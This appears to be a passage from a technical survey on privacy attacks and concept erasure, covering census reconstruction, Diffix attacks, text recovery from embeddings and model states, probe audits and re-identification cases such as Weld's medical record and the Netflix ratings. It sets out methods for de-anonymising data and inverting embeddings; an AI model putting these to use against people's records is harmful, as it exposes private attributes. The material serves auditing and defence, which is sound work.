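To attach names, the attacker needs a file that lists people's names, addresses, sex and ages. Abowd and colleagues tried two. One combined data that the Bureau had bought from four companies around 2010, and only 37.1% of its entries agreed with the census on the person, block, sex and age group. The other was a best case for the attacker, with these details copied from the census itself but without race or ethnicity. They matched each file to the rebuilt records, added the race and ethnicity from those records, and compared the results with people's confidential census answers.

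With the commercial file, the attack assigned a race and ethnicity to 166 million people, 68 million of them correctly. With the best-case file, it was correct for 208.5 million out of 268 million.

People on the same block often have the same race, so an attacker could do well by guessing. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, raised this objection to the Bureau's earlier results. They simulated random guessing, and their match rate was about the same as the Bureau's 46.5% for exact records, according to *shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021), a blog post about the dispute. Ruggles argues that a count of matches can measure the threat only when compared with random guessing.

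Abowd and colleagues object that Ruggles and Van Riper let several simulated people match the same real record, which raises the score. But they added guessing baselines to their own study, and these support Ruggles and Van Riper on the national totals. With the commercial file, always guessing the block's most common race and ethnicity was right 45.9% of the time, compared with 41.2% for the attack.

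Abowd and colleagues reply that a breach occurs when the published tables allow an inference that would have been impossible without the person's own record. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents identify as White alone, so a guess that a particular resident is White will probably be right, and would be just as likely to be right if that resident had never answered the census. They therefore looked at people on blocks with a single solution who were the only resident of their sex and age group and whose race or ethnicity differed from the block's most common one. The attack found a matching record for 2.4 million of these 3.4 million people, and 95.2% of those matches were correct.

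| How the attacker infers race and ethnicity, using the best-case file | Right, among everyone matched | Right, among the matched people who stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt records | 77.9% | 95.2% |
| Most common answer on the block | 76.6% | 2.5% |
| Random draw in proportion to the block's residents | 66.3% | 20.2% |

The 2.5% is close to zero because the group was defined as people who differ from the most common answer. The random draw is a fairer comparison, and the attack beats it by a wide margin.

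The 95.2% is still not an outsider's success rate, because Abowd and colleagues used confidential answers to decide who belonged to the group. They repeated the analysis with the commercial file and got 95.4%, but counted only people whom that file placed on the correct block. An attacker who bought the file would not know which entries those were.

Swapping hid nearly a million of the 3.4 million people who stood out. The original file contains a matching record for all of them, but the swapped file contains one for only 2.4 million. More swapping would not have solved the problem. When Abowd and colleagues swapped half of all households in an experiment, about 78% of the attack's matches in this group were still correct, and the statistics became much less accurate.

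Historians of the census make a different objection. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, notes that there is no documented case of an outsider using the decennial census to reveal an identified person's answers. Keller and Abowd respond by comparing the risk to a hole in a firewall, which an organisation should fix before anyone breaks in. The two positions are compatible, because the absence of known attacks is weak evidence about whether an attack would work. But it does matter for deciding how much accuracy an agency should give up to prevent one, and the Bureau gave up some in 2020 by adding random noise to its counts.

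### Ranking uncertain records

Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer made another criticism in 2023. They argued that many different sets of records usually fit the published tables, so an attacker cannot tell which is real. This criticism does not apply to the 97 million people on blocks where only one set of records fits the person-level tables. For other data, an attacker needs a way to judge which rebuilt records to trust.

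Dick, Dwork and colleagues (2022) proposed a simple reconstruction method in *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics*. Their program starts with random records, adjusts them until their totals come close to the published ones, and rounds the result to valid records. It repeats this process many times with fresh randomness, then ranks records by how many runs they appear in. If each run were a random draw from all the datasets that fit the published totals, the records that appeared most often would also be the most likely to be real. Dick and colleagues acknowledge that their program doesn't sample exactly this way, so the evidence that the ranking works comes from experiments.

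The researchers tested the attack on artificial records that the Bureau had released to resemble the 2010 census. For census tracts, which typically have a few thousand residents, more than 90% of the top-ranked records matched the test data when the block was left out. This held as long as the attacker took no more than about half as many records as there were distinct records in that data. The researchers also compared the attack with rankings based only on knowledge of the population, such as which types of people are common in the county or state. The attack beat all of these except the most local one, which was based on a random half of the tract's own records. When they started the program from that half instead of from random records, it beat that ranking too. The published totals therefore revealed more than knowledge of the local population did.

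Sánchez and colleagues, who include both Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer, reran the experiments and counted how many people shared each record. The top-ranked records were the most common ones. At block level, the correlation between how often a record appeared in the data and how often the program rebuilt it was above 0.96. If 50 people share a record, finding it doesn't identify any of them. People with a unique record are the easiest to identify, but their records rarely ranked near the top. Across all its runs, the program also produced types of record that didn't exist, and these were 4 to 48 times as numerous as the types in the real data.

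Dick and colleagues replied that having identical records does not protect people. In their example, an attacker knows that a survey includes exactly two 46-year-old married men with a certain race and education. If the two men's records are identical, the attacker learns the citizenship and income of both without having to tell them apart. Sánchez and colleagues answered that the attacker would have to rule out other records with the same known details but different incomes, and that the program produces many false records of this kind.

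The reply is right in principle, since identifying someone's row is only one way to learn about them. But the example was hypothetical, and the experiments do not show that the ranking finds the people whom disclosure would harm most. The number of invented records also matters less than it seems, because an attacker can ignore the lowest-ranked records, which are the least certain. The strongest evidence of harm to people who stand out is still the Bureau's own attack.

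### When many datasets fit the tables

Race and ethnicity are also only mildly sensitive. Abowd and colleagues chose them as an illustration, and suggest that more people would mind if an attacker could find out whether their child was adopted or whether they had exceeded the occupancy limit in their lease. The census's household tables cover more sensitive subjects than its person tables, but the household tables contain too little information to determine every record.

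Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed in *Generate-then-Verify* that an attacker can still be certain about parts of such data. They used artificial household records from the Bureau with ten columns, including home ownership, household size, type of couple, and the age and race of the householder. They chose 500 blocks, typically with about ten households each. Every block had at least two solutions, so looking for a unique solution failed on all of them.

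Their attack has two steps:

1. **Generate.** Find 100 sets of households that fit the tables, and list every claim that is true in all of them, such as "exactly one household here has a Black householder aged 25 to 34 who rents".
2. **Verify.** For each claim, add the condition that it is false and ask the solver for a set of households that still fits the tables. If none exists, the claim must be true of the real data.

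The verification step makes a confidence score unnecessary. It uses every table at once, even to check a claim about only a few columns.

The published tables combine at most four columns, so claims about six or more cannot be read directly from them. Liu and colleagues proved at least one claim that singled out a household by six columns on about 80% of the blocks, and by eight columns on about 40%. The six-column claims singled out more than a quarter of the households, and the eight-column claims about a tenth. Liu and colleagues recovered all ten columns for only 13 of nearly 5,000 households.

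They also checked whether someone who knew the makeup of the surrounding tract or state could have guessed these claims. The median probability that a claim would be true of a random set of households was below 2% in almost every comparison.

Agencies have often withheld small counts to protect people, so Liu and colleagues repeated the attack on 250 of the blocks after removing every count equal to one. The number of households they could single out using six columns fell from 669 to 249. Removing the zeros as well reduced it to 47, but withholding both meant deleting 94% of the published numbers.

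### Diffix and questions chosen by the attacker

The Bureau chose its tables before any attacker saw them. *Anonymization*, a review of the field, describes the Bureau's own attack as the only known successful attack of the Dinur–Nissim kind on real tables fixed in advance. An attacker who can choose the questions is closer to the theorem's setting.

Diffix was a commercial system of this sort, developed by the German company Aircloak and researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems. It let analysts ask unlimited questions of a confidential database and added a little noise to each answer. The noise was "sticky", meaning the same question always got the same noise, so nobody could remove it by repeating a question and averaging the answers.

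Aircloak offered a bounty for successful attacks, and Aloni Cohen attempted one with Kobbi Nissim, who had co-proved the 2003 theorem. Their attack needed counts over random groups of customers. Diffix added more noise to questions with more conditions, so naming each member of a group would have added a lot of noise. Cohen and Nissim instead selected customers by applying an arithmetic formula to their ID numbers, which counted as a single condition but picked out an effectively random group. They then used linear programming to recover which customers had a particular loan status. Dick and colleagues cite this work as a practical example of reconstruction by linear programming.

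Another team, led by Andrea Gadotti, attacked the sticky noise itself. Part of the noise depended on which people matched a question, so differences between the noise in related answers revealed whether a particular person matched. Diffix's designers had planned for averaging attacks, and both teams got around that defence by asking different questions and combining the answers.

### Attacking the whole release

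According to Keller and Abowd, the Bureau's earlier risk assessments checked whether people stood out in a single table or a small set of tables, and whether published individual records matched outside files. The assessments did not cover an attacker who combines tables to rebuild individual records, so the Bureau had never tested the belief that tables were safer than records against the attack most likely to disprove it.

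An auditor of an erasure claim can make the same mistake by testing each output separately when an adversary will receive several. Suppose a company releases the edited activations from three layers of a model, and a probe fails to recover the concept from any single layer. The auditor should still train a probe on all three layers together, along with anything else the adversary will receive.

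## Testing an erased representation with stronger readers and combined outputs

The published tables for one census block in Alabama fit only one set of 16 residents. An embedding can identify its input text in a similar way. It carries many facts about the text, such as its subject and tone, and each fact rules out some texts. If only one text fits them all, the embedding determines everything about that text, including the gender of a person the text calls "she". Erasing gender from the embedding then achieves little if the rest of the embedding still identifies the text.

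After LEACE removes one dimension from a BERT embedding, 767 remain. Stored at 16 bits each, they hold over 12,000 bits, while a passage of 32 tokens (words or fragments of words) from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 480. The passage would easily fit, so whether an attacker can recover it depends on what information the embedding retains and how hard that is to extract.

### Recovering text from embeddings

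Companies often store embeddings of documents in searchable databases, sometimes without the documents themselves. In 2023 Morris and colleagues introduced vec2text, which turns embeddings back into text. One network generates a first draft of the text from the embedding. A second network compares the draft's embedding with the original embedding and revises the draft, repeating this several times. The attacker needs the stolen embeddings and must be able to run the same embedding model on other texts, which anyone can do with a commercial model.

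*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) reports that the vec2text attack, in its best setting, recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly. Elaasar and Lopes trained the attack on newer commercial models and tested it on sentences of 60 to 80 characters, 800 of each type. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces. The figures for a model from Mistral were 31.6% and 18.5%. Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about 62 hours on five graphics processors.

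These figures probably understate the risk to a single concept. An attacker who wants to know someone's gender can use an imperfect reconstruction as long as the pronoun is correct. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often specific facts such as gender survived.

Newer attacks need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, an attack by Kim and colleagues that needs no prior training and no leaked text-embedding pairs. A language model proposes sentences, and the attacker embeds them with their own model. As it runs, the attack learns a linear map from those embeddings to the victim's and uses it to score the sentences.

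These experiments all attacked unedited embeddings, so they don't measure how well inversion works after LEACE. But there is no obvious reason for it to fail. An attacker who knows the eraser, or has estimated it from labelled examples, can apply it to embeddings of their own texts and train vec2text on the results. And since LEACE is an affine map, the map Zero2Text has to learn would still be nearly linear.

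### Whether a model's states determine its input

A language model computes a vector, or state, for every token of its input. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different inputs almost never end in the same state in standard decoder-only models, the type behind most chatbots, even though parts of the computation discard information.

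For two different prompts, the proof treats the squared distance between their final states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, which means it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of weights with no volume. At least one choice of weights gives the two prompts different states, so the function is not zero everywhere. Random starting weights therefore give the prompts different states with probability one. Nikolaou and colleagues show that gradient descent cannot map a set of weights with positive volume into one with no volume, so the states still differ with probability one after training. The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, a limited prompt length and a finite number of training steps with step sizes below one.

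They also looked for collisions in real models. Among 100,000 prompts, which form about 5 billion pairs, no two had the same final state in any model or layer they tested.

The recovery algorithm, SIPIT, works from left to right. The first state depends only on the first token, so the attacker tries tokens until one reproduces that state. The second state depends on the first two tokens, but the attacker already knows the first and has only the second to find. Using gradients to choose which tokens to try first, SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from the small version of GPT-2, in an average of 28 seconds each. It also works on noisy states if the noise is less than half the distance between the two closest candidate states.

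The attacker can also tell when a recovery has failed. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used a slower method that recovered up to 97.5% of 10-token prompts exactly. They then ran each recovered prompt through the model and compared the resulting states with the stolen ones. By the end of a prompt, the mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for wrong recoveries than for correct ones. The census attackers could check their results in a similar way.

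Both methods need the model's weights and the states at every position. The theorem implies that the last state alone determines the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from that state to future work. Rounding can also make different prompts produce the same state. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no such collisions in LLaMA-3 or Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits.

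The theorem does not cover erased states, but erasing one direction would probably make few pairs of states identical. Two different states become identical after the edit only if their difference lies exactly along the deleted direction, which would be a coincidence for most pairs of prompts. An attacker could therefore still run SIPIT, applying the eraser to every candidate state before comparing it with the stolen one.

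Even so, a representation can determine a concept without making it readable. An encrypted message determines the original text, but someone without the key can't read that text. Claims about erasure therefore need a measure that depends on the reader.

### Information that a limited reader can use

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, use a measure called $\mathcal{V}$-information, where $\mathcal{V}$ is a reader class. It compares how well readers in that class predict the concept with and without the representation:

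$$\mathcal{V}\text{-information} = L_{\text{without}} - L_{\text{with}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{with}}$ is the lowest expected log loss that any reader in $\mathcal{V}$ achieves when given $X$, and $L_{\text{without}}$ is the lowest without $X$. For a concept that splits the population in half, an ordinary logistic regression can gain between 0 and 1 bit. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible reader, $\mathcal{V}$-information equals mutual information, the standard measure of statistical dependence.

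An eraser guards the concept to within $\varepsilon$ if less than $\varepsilon$ of this information remains. When $\mathcal{V}$ consists of log-linear models (binary or multiclass logistic regression), this condition is called log-linear guardedness. Data that LEACE has made exactly linearly guarded meet this condition for every positive $\varepsilon$.

Under the data-processing inequality, no computation on $X$ can produce an output with more mutual information about $Z$ than $X$ had. $\mathcal{V}$-information can violate this inequality because the computation may do work that readers in $\mathcal{V}$ cannot. For example, decrypting a message adds no mutual information about its contents, but it makes them readable to someone without the key. An output computed from a guarded embedding is therefore not necessarily safe to release.

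### When one yes-or-no answer is safe

Suppose a company keeps its guarded embeddings private and releases only a linear classifier's prediction of whether each person is a surgeon or a nurse. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this prediction leaks less than $\varepsilon$ about a binary concept.

A reader who sees the verdict can guess "man" for surgeons and "woman" for nurses, or the reverse, or guess the same for everybody. Each of these strategies either applies a single linear cut-off to the embedding or ignores it. If the embedding is already guarded against all such strategies, the reader can't learn anything new from the verdict.

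The proof assumes that the concept and the verdict each have two values, and that no embedding lies exactly on the classifier's boundary. It also assumes guardedness against "discretized" readers, which output one of two fixed probabilities depending on which side of a cut-off the embedding falls. LEACE's proof doesn't establish this kind of guardedness, because it covers only convex losses. The earlier four-point example is linearly guarded, yet a "yes" to the question "Do the two numbers sum to more than 1?" proves that $Z$ is 1.

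A second result uses accuracy and is easier to check. Suppose half the population are men and no linear classifier can identify gender with accuracy above $\tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$. Then the shares of men and women whom a linear classifier labels as surgeons differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. If the gap were larger, predicting gender from the surgeon label would exceed that accuracy limit. For example, if the best linear accuracy is 52%, the gap is at most 4 percentage points.

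Neither result covers combinations of answers. In the same four-point example, the sign of either number alone reveals nothing about $Z$, but the two signs together determine it, because $Z$ is 1 when they match. The insurer's two counts of employees with lupus are similarly harmless separately but not together.

### How a classifier with several labels recovers the concept

A classifier with four labels can give both of those answers at once. Ravfogel and colleagues describe one that computes four linear scores and reports the label with the highest:

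| Label | Score | Score at (1, 1) | Score at (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 | 0 |
| Only the second positive | $-x_1 + x_2$ | 0 | 2 |
| Both negative | $-x_1 - x_2$ | −2 | 0 |
| Only the first positive | $x_1 - x_2$ | 0 | −2 |

Each score has the same average for both values of $Z$, so the scores are linearly guarded. Choosing the highest score is a nonlinear operation that identifies the point's quadrant. A second linear reader, given only that label, can then predict $Z$ without error by assigning a value to each quadrant.

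The same method works in more dimensions. If several flat boundaries through the origin divide the space into regions where everyone has the same value of the concept, each region can have its own label. That label's score is the sum of a person's signed distances from all the boundaries, with signs chosen so that every term is positive inside the region. The label for a person's own region then always has the highest score. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the labels can reveal almost the full bit about a binary concept, even when the embeddings are log-linearly guarded.

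This weakens the argument for putting an eraser just before a classifier's last layer, which *Null It Out* proposed. The last layer's scores are linear, but the classifier usually reports the label with the highest score. If it has more than two labels, linear guardedness does not guarantee that the reported label is free of gender information.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested both cases on the biographies, using BERT embeddings from which R-LACE had erased gender. Logistic regression then identified gender at most 2 percentage points better than always guessing the more common gender. For the two-label case, they trained profession classifiers on 15 random pairs of professions. The labels leaked much less about gender than the original embeddings did, as the theorem suggests. Binary classifiers trained specifically to leak gender leaked somewhat more than the profession classifiers. Ravfogel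 and colleagues attribute this to R-LACE working imperfectly on new data.

For the case with more labels, they trained a classifier and a second linear model together, so that the second could predict gender from the classifier's output. They tried 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 labels. With 4 to 8 labels, the label alone revealed almost all the information about gender.

Those labels were no longer related to professions, so the experiment doesn't show how much a classifier trained on real labels for the 28 professions would leak. The result is more worrying for anyone releasing the embeddings themselves, because the two linear models together form a neural network with only 4 to 8 hidden units. Even a very small nonlinear reader could therefore undo this erasure.

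### Nonlinear probes before and after erasure

In 2019, Gonen and Goldberg recovered gender from debiased word vectors with a nonlinear classifier. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tried to erase nonlinear information as well, using kernels. A kernel is a similarity function that lets a linear method use many nonlinear features, such as products of coordinates, without computing them one by one. They ran the R-LACE game on these features, then trained a network to turn the result back into ordinary word vectors.

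Before erasure, classifiers identified a word's gender association with over 99% accuracy, whichever kernel they used. Afterwards, a classifier with the same kernel and settings as the eraser averaged between 49% and 75%, depending on the kernel. But other classifiers could still detect the association. When the eraser used a polynomial kernel, a matching classifier scored 59%, while a polynomial classifier with different settings scored 98%. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97% whichever kernel the eraser used.

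Classifiers with a sigmoid kernel scored 49% after each of these edits, worse than linear classifiers. An auditor who chose that kernel as the nonlinear probe would have reported complete erasure.

In October 2026, Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, published a comparison of current erasers. They removed the background from photographs of birds, gender from biographies of surgeons and nurses, dialect from tweets, and references to gender or sexual orientation from online comments. They measured leakage as twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, written here as a percentage. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on people with and without the concept, so 0 means chance and 100 means perfect prediction. Pont and Garth required linear leakage below 10 for the erasers, and then measured what a tuned neural network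 could recover:

| Eraser | Birds | Biographies | Tweets | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8 | 98.9 | 56.0 | 42.8 |
| INLP | 71.0 | 93.6 | 53.0 | 31.4 |
| LEACE | 74.6 | 98.1 | 55.1 | 36.0 |
| R-LACE | 74.5 | 98.0 | 55.0 | 36.4 |
| KRaM | 40.7 | 76.6 | 36.4 | 11.4 |

On the biographies, LEACE reduced the network's balanced accuracy at identifying gender only from about 99.4% to 99.0%. This agrees with Saillenfest and Lemberger's result on a wider range of professions. KRaM, a nonlinear eraser from 2023, did much better than the linear erasers but often lost more of the information needed for other tasks. Even after KRaM, the network's balanced accuracy was about 88%. Obliviator and other recent nonlinear methods also have trade-offs.

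This is partly because linear erasers change the representations so little. Pont and Garth compared them before and after editing using centered kernel alignment, a similarity measure with a maximum of 100%. LEACE's output scored about 99% on the comments and about 86% on the birds. LEACE makes the two groups' averages coincide but leaves much of the other structure that separates the groups.

### How to run a probe audit

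These results suggest a procedure for auditing an erased representation:

1. List everything the adversary will receive. If the release includes several layers, several documents by the same person, or a classifier's labels as well as the embeddings, give the probes all of them together.
2. Divide the labelled examples into four sets: one for fitting the eraser, one for training the probes, one for tuning them, and one for the final score. Keep all the documents by one person in the same set.
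3. Train new probes on the edited representations. A probe trained before the edit may fail only because the concept has moved.
4. Use several kinds of probe, including linear models, kernel methods with several kernels and settings, nearest-neighbour methods and neural networks of different depths. Search directly for the most accurate linear cut-off as well, since logistic regression can miss it.
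5. Tune each kind as seriously as an adversary would. Pont and Garth tried one, two and three hidden layers and several learning rates, trained for up to 200 passes through the data, and chose the best version on the tuning set.
6. Run the same probes on the unedited representations. If a probe can't find the concept there, its failure after the edit shows nothing about the eraser.
7. Try to reconstruct the input, then look for the concept in the reconstruction.
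8. Use the final set once, and report every probe's score with its uncertainty.

The score that counts as successful erasure depends on the claim. For a concept, the benchmark is usually the score of the best constant guess. For deleted training data, it is the score on a model retrained without those data, since a model that has never seen cats may still represent them differently from dogs. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with retrained models in *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, which tested methods meant to make models forget a class. Linear probes detected the forgotten class up to 15.4 percentage points more accurately than they did in a retrained model, even in some models that appeared from their outputs to have forgotten it.

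### How much a probe's score can establish

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple margin of error for one probe. If the probe's true accuracy is $p$ and it scores $\hat{p}$ on $n$ independent test cases, then

$$\Pr\big(|\hat{p} - p| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

For 95% confidence, set the right side to 0.05 and solve for $t$. With 10,000 cases,

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2 \times 10{,}000}} \approx 0.0136,$$

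or about 1.4 percentage points either side. A probe that scores 50.6% on a balanced concept therefore has a true accuracy between about 49.2% and 52.0%. With 1,000 cases, the margin would be 4.3 points.

The bound holds for any kind of probe, provided the auditor fixed the probe before looking at the test cases and the cases are independent draws from the population that the claim covers. If the auditor tests 20 probes on the same 10,000 cases and wants all 20 intervals to hold at once, the margin rises to about 1.8 points.

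A small remaining advantage can still matter to an adversary who has many outputs about one person. Suppose a probe predicts an author's gender correctly 52% of the time, and the adversary has embeddings of 1,000 documents by that author. If the errors were independent, a majority vote would be correct about 90% of the time. Real errors would probably be correlated, which would make the vote less accurate. Still, an auditor who scores each document separately would miss this attack.

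More test cases reduce the margin of error for the probes an auditor tried, but they don't show what an untried probe could recover. After kernel erasure, 10,000 test cases would have given a precise estimate of the sigmoid classifier's score, near 49%, while a small neural network could still reach 97%. A probe trained on 5,000 biographies may also miss a pattern that the same kind of probe would learn from a million. The auditor can check for this by training on increasing amounts of data and seeing whether the score is still rising at the largest amount.

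No set of practical probes can prove that a concept was erased. Suppose each person's gender were securely encrypted with a secret key and the result appended to the embedding. A practical probe without the key could do no better than guess from the appended part, however much data it had, but anyone with the key could read every person's gender without error. Ordinary training is unlikely to encrypt anything, but the example shows that probes can fail even when the embedding fully reveals the concept.

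*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) compares an image classifier that is supposed to have forgotten a class with ten models retrained without that class. If the classifier falls clearly outside the range of the retrained models, the paper reports a detected trace. If it falls inside, the paper reports only "no signature" and states that this does not certify forgetting. An auditor of concept erasure could report a failed search in the same way: "The best of 20 probes, each trained on 50,000 edited embeddings, scored 50.6% on 10,000 new people, and with 95% confidence none of the 20 has a true accuracy above 52.4%."

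## Testing with side information: linkage attacks and conditional leakage

The 20 probes in that example saw only the edited embeddings. A real adversary might also know the people's occupations, or have a list of their names and birthdays. Two well-known attacks on databases show how much such facts can add. In both, the owner had removed the names and considered the data anonymous. The attackers then matched the file to public information.

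### A governor's hospital record

In the mid-1990s, the commission that buys health insurance for Massachusetts state employees held records on about 135,000 employees and their relatives. Each record listed nearly a hundred details, including diagnosis, medication, and the patient's birth date, sex and ZIP code. The commission believed the data were anonymous, so it gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry.

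*k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) describes how easily someone could attach names to these records. Sweeney paid $20 for the Cambridge voter list, which gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex. William Weld, then the governor of Massachusetts, lived in Cambridge. Six people on the list had his birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his ZIP code. His birth date, sex and ZIP code were also in the insurance data, where they led to his medical record. Sweeney estimated that these three details probably single out 87% of Americans.

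Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, argues that the voter list could not have proved that the medical record was Weld's. The list covered only about 55% of Cambridge's residents, so an unlisted man could have shared Weld's birthday and ZIP code. Barth-Jones estimates only a 62% chance that no other man of Weld's age in the ZIP code had the same birthday. The news coverage made the match certain. After Weld collapsed at a graduation ceremony in May 1996, newspapers reported the hospital, the tests and the diagnosis of influenza, which anyone could compare with the record.

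Barth-Jones concludes that most people were much harder to identify than Weld. That correction is fair, but it doesn't make the data easier to publish safely. Removing birth dates would have blocked the match with the voter list, yet the admission date and diagnosis would still have identified Weld.

### k-anonymity

Sweeney's remedy starts by listing the attributes that an outsider could use to link the data to another source, such as birth date, sex and ZIP code. Together these are called the quasi-identifier. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it appears at least $k$ times. Publishers usually achieve this by making values less precise, for example by giving a birth year instead of a date. These four rows come from Sweeney's own example, where $k$ is 2:

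| Race | Birth year | Sex | ZIP code | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1965 | m | 0214* | Shortness of breath |
| Black | 1965 | m | 0214* | Chest pain |
| Black | 1965 | f | 0213* | Hypertension |
| Black | 1965 | f | 0213* | Hypertension |

An attacker who finds one of the men on a voter list cannot tell which of the first two rows is his. But both women have hypertension, so an attacker who knows that one of them is in the table learns her diagnosis without knowing which row is hers. Dick and colleagues give a similar example of two men with identical records.

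Sweeney notes that the guarantee also assumes the publisher can identify every attribute outsiders might have, and she acknowledges that this is not always possible. In Weld's case, the newspapers had printed his diagnosis, which a publisher would normally treat as the secret to protect and leave out of the quasi-identifier.

The publisher's own earlier releases count as outside information too. Sweeney gives two 2-anonymous versions of a table of 12 patients, only one of whom has hypertension. The first version lists that patient as a woman born in 1965 whose ZIP code starts with 0213. The second lists the patient as white, born in the 1960s and living in 02139. Joining the two versions on the diagnosis singles out a white woman who was born in 1965 and lives in 02139.

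### Netflix ratings

In October 2006, the film rental company Netflix published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, roughly an eighth of its customers, and offered $1 million for a better recommendation system. It had removed the subscribers' names, leaving only the ratings and their dates. Netflix told contestants that even subscribers who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably find themselves in the data.

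In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) tested how much an attacker would need to know to single out a person's record. Their program compares a few known ratings and dates with every record, giving more weight to films that few people have rated. It accepts the best match only if it scores well above the second best. With eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong, and dates known to within 14 days, the attacker could single out 99% of records. Two ratings with dates known to within three days, which an office conversation about films could reveal, were enough for 68%.

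Narayanan and Shmatikov then used public ratings on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb) as real side information. The site's rules on collecting data limited them to a few dozen users, and they found a match for two. The matched records scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next-best candidates, whereas the gap for nearly all the other users was at most 2. One matched record included strong opinions on political documentaries, religious films and films with gay themes, none of which the user had rated publicly. They could not confirm either identity, and the sample is too small to show how many subscribers were at risk.

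The result is a serious problem for k-anonymity because no fixed list of attributes could serve as the quasi-identifier. Any film might identify somebody, and the identifying films differ from person to person. Most subscribers had no close match in the file, so treating every film as part of the quasi-identifier would mean blurring the data until they were useless.

Later attacks succeeded against data that experts had prepared. Harvard and MIT published k-anonymous records of students on their online learning platform, EdX, with $k$ set to 5. Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, identified three of the students through LinkedIn and found that thousands more were potentially vulnerable. Cohen also proved that some k-anonymous tables leak even when the publisher includes every attribute in the quasi-identifier. Suppose a program that hides values only when necessary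 hides a yes-or-no answer in two rows that otherwise match. If the answers had been the same, the program could have left them visible, so one must be "yes" and the other "no". The proof covers programs that never hide more than necessary and that blur values in fixed steps, such as from city to country. Cohen did not test commercial software.

### Imputation and conditional leakage

An erased embedding is more like a Netflix record than a row in a hospital table. It has hundreds of numbers, and nobody can predict which of them an outside fact will help interpret. But one kind of outside fact is easy to anticipate, because conveying it is the purpose of the release.

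Suppose a hospital shares embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can build detectors for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Pneumothorax is the permitted task label, written $W$. The hospital wants to hide whether the patient had a chest tube, $Z$, since that reveals past treatment. Doctors often treat pneumothorax with a chest tube, so the diagnosis already says a good deal about the tube. He and colleagues separate two ways of learning $Z$ from the released embedding $E'$:

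- **Imputation** is inferring $Z$ from $W$. It is possible whenever the two are associated ($Z \not\perp W$), even for someone who never sees the embedding.
- **Conditional leakage** is what the embedding reveals about $Z$ beyond what $W$ reveals. It exists whenever $E'$ and $Z$ are still associated among people with the same value of $W$ ($E' \not\perp Z \mid W$).

An eraser can't prevent imputation by someone who already knows $W$, so an audit has to measure imputation separately. Jayaraman and Evans (2022) did this in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* for attacks that use a trained model to guess a missing fact about people. In one experiment on Texas hospital records, each attacker named the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic. An attacker who had 5,000 similar records but no access to the model was right for 62% of them. An attacker who could also query the model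 got 60%, and one who could also inspect its internals got 64%, so access to the model added almost nothing.

With only 50 similar records, the attacker without the model was right 24% of the time, while the one who could inspect the model's internals was right 50% of the time. How much a release helps an attacker therefore depends on what the attacker already knows, and the comparison is fair only if both attackers start with the same side information.

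### A release that is independent of the concept and still reveals it

Suppose $W$ and $Z$ are independent fair coin tosses, each recorded as 0 or 1. The release $E'$ is their exclusive-or, which is 0 if $W$ and $Z$ are equal and 1 if they differ.

| $W$ | $Z$ | $E'$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

$E'$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whether $Z$ is 0 or 1. No reader can do better than guess $Z$ from $E'$ alone, so the erasure is complete by the usual definition. But anyone who also knows $W$ can work out $Z$ exactly. For example, if $W$ and $E'$ are both 1, $Z$ must be 0.

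The attack does not rely on imputation, because $W$ alone carries no information about $Z$. The release is like an encrypted copy of $Z$, with $W$ as the key. This matters in practice because owners often publish embeddings with the task labels so that others can train on them.

### Why global erasure and conditional erasure conflict

In the exclusive-or example, $W$ and $Z$ are independent. When they are associated, He and colleagues prove that no release can be linearly guarded both overall and within each value of $W$ while keeping a linear signal for the task. (A linear task signal means that people with and without the permitted label have different average representations.)

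Imagine 100 nurses, of whom 75 are women, and 100 surgeons, of whom 25 are women. The embedding is a single score, 6 for every nurse and 0 for every surgeon, so it reveals nothing about gender beyond what profession reveals. But the women's average is 4.5 and the men's is 1.5, so the score isn't linearly guarded. A simple repair is to subtract the difference, 3, from every woman's score.

| | Score before | Score after |
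|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 6 | 3 |
| Male nurses | 6 | 6 |
| Female surgeons | 0 | −3 |
| Male surgeons | 0 | 0 |
| Average for women | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Average for men | 1.5 | 1.5 |

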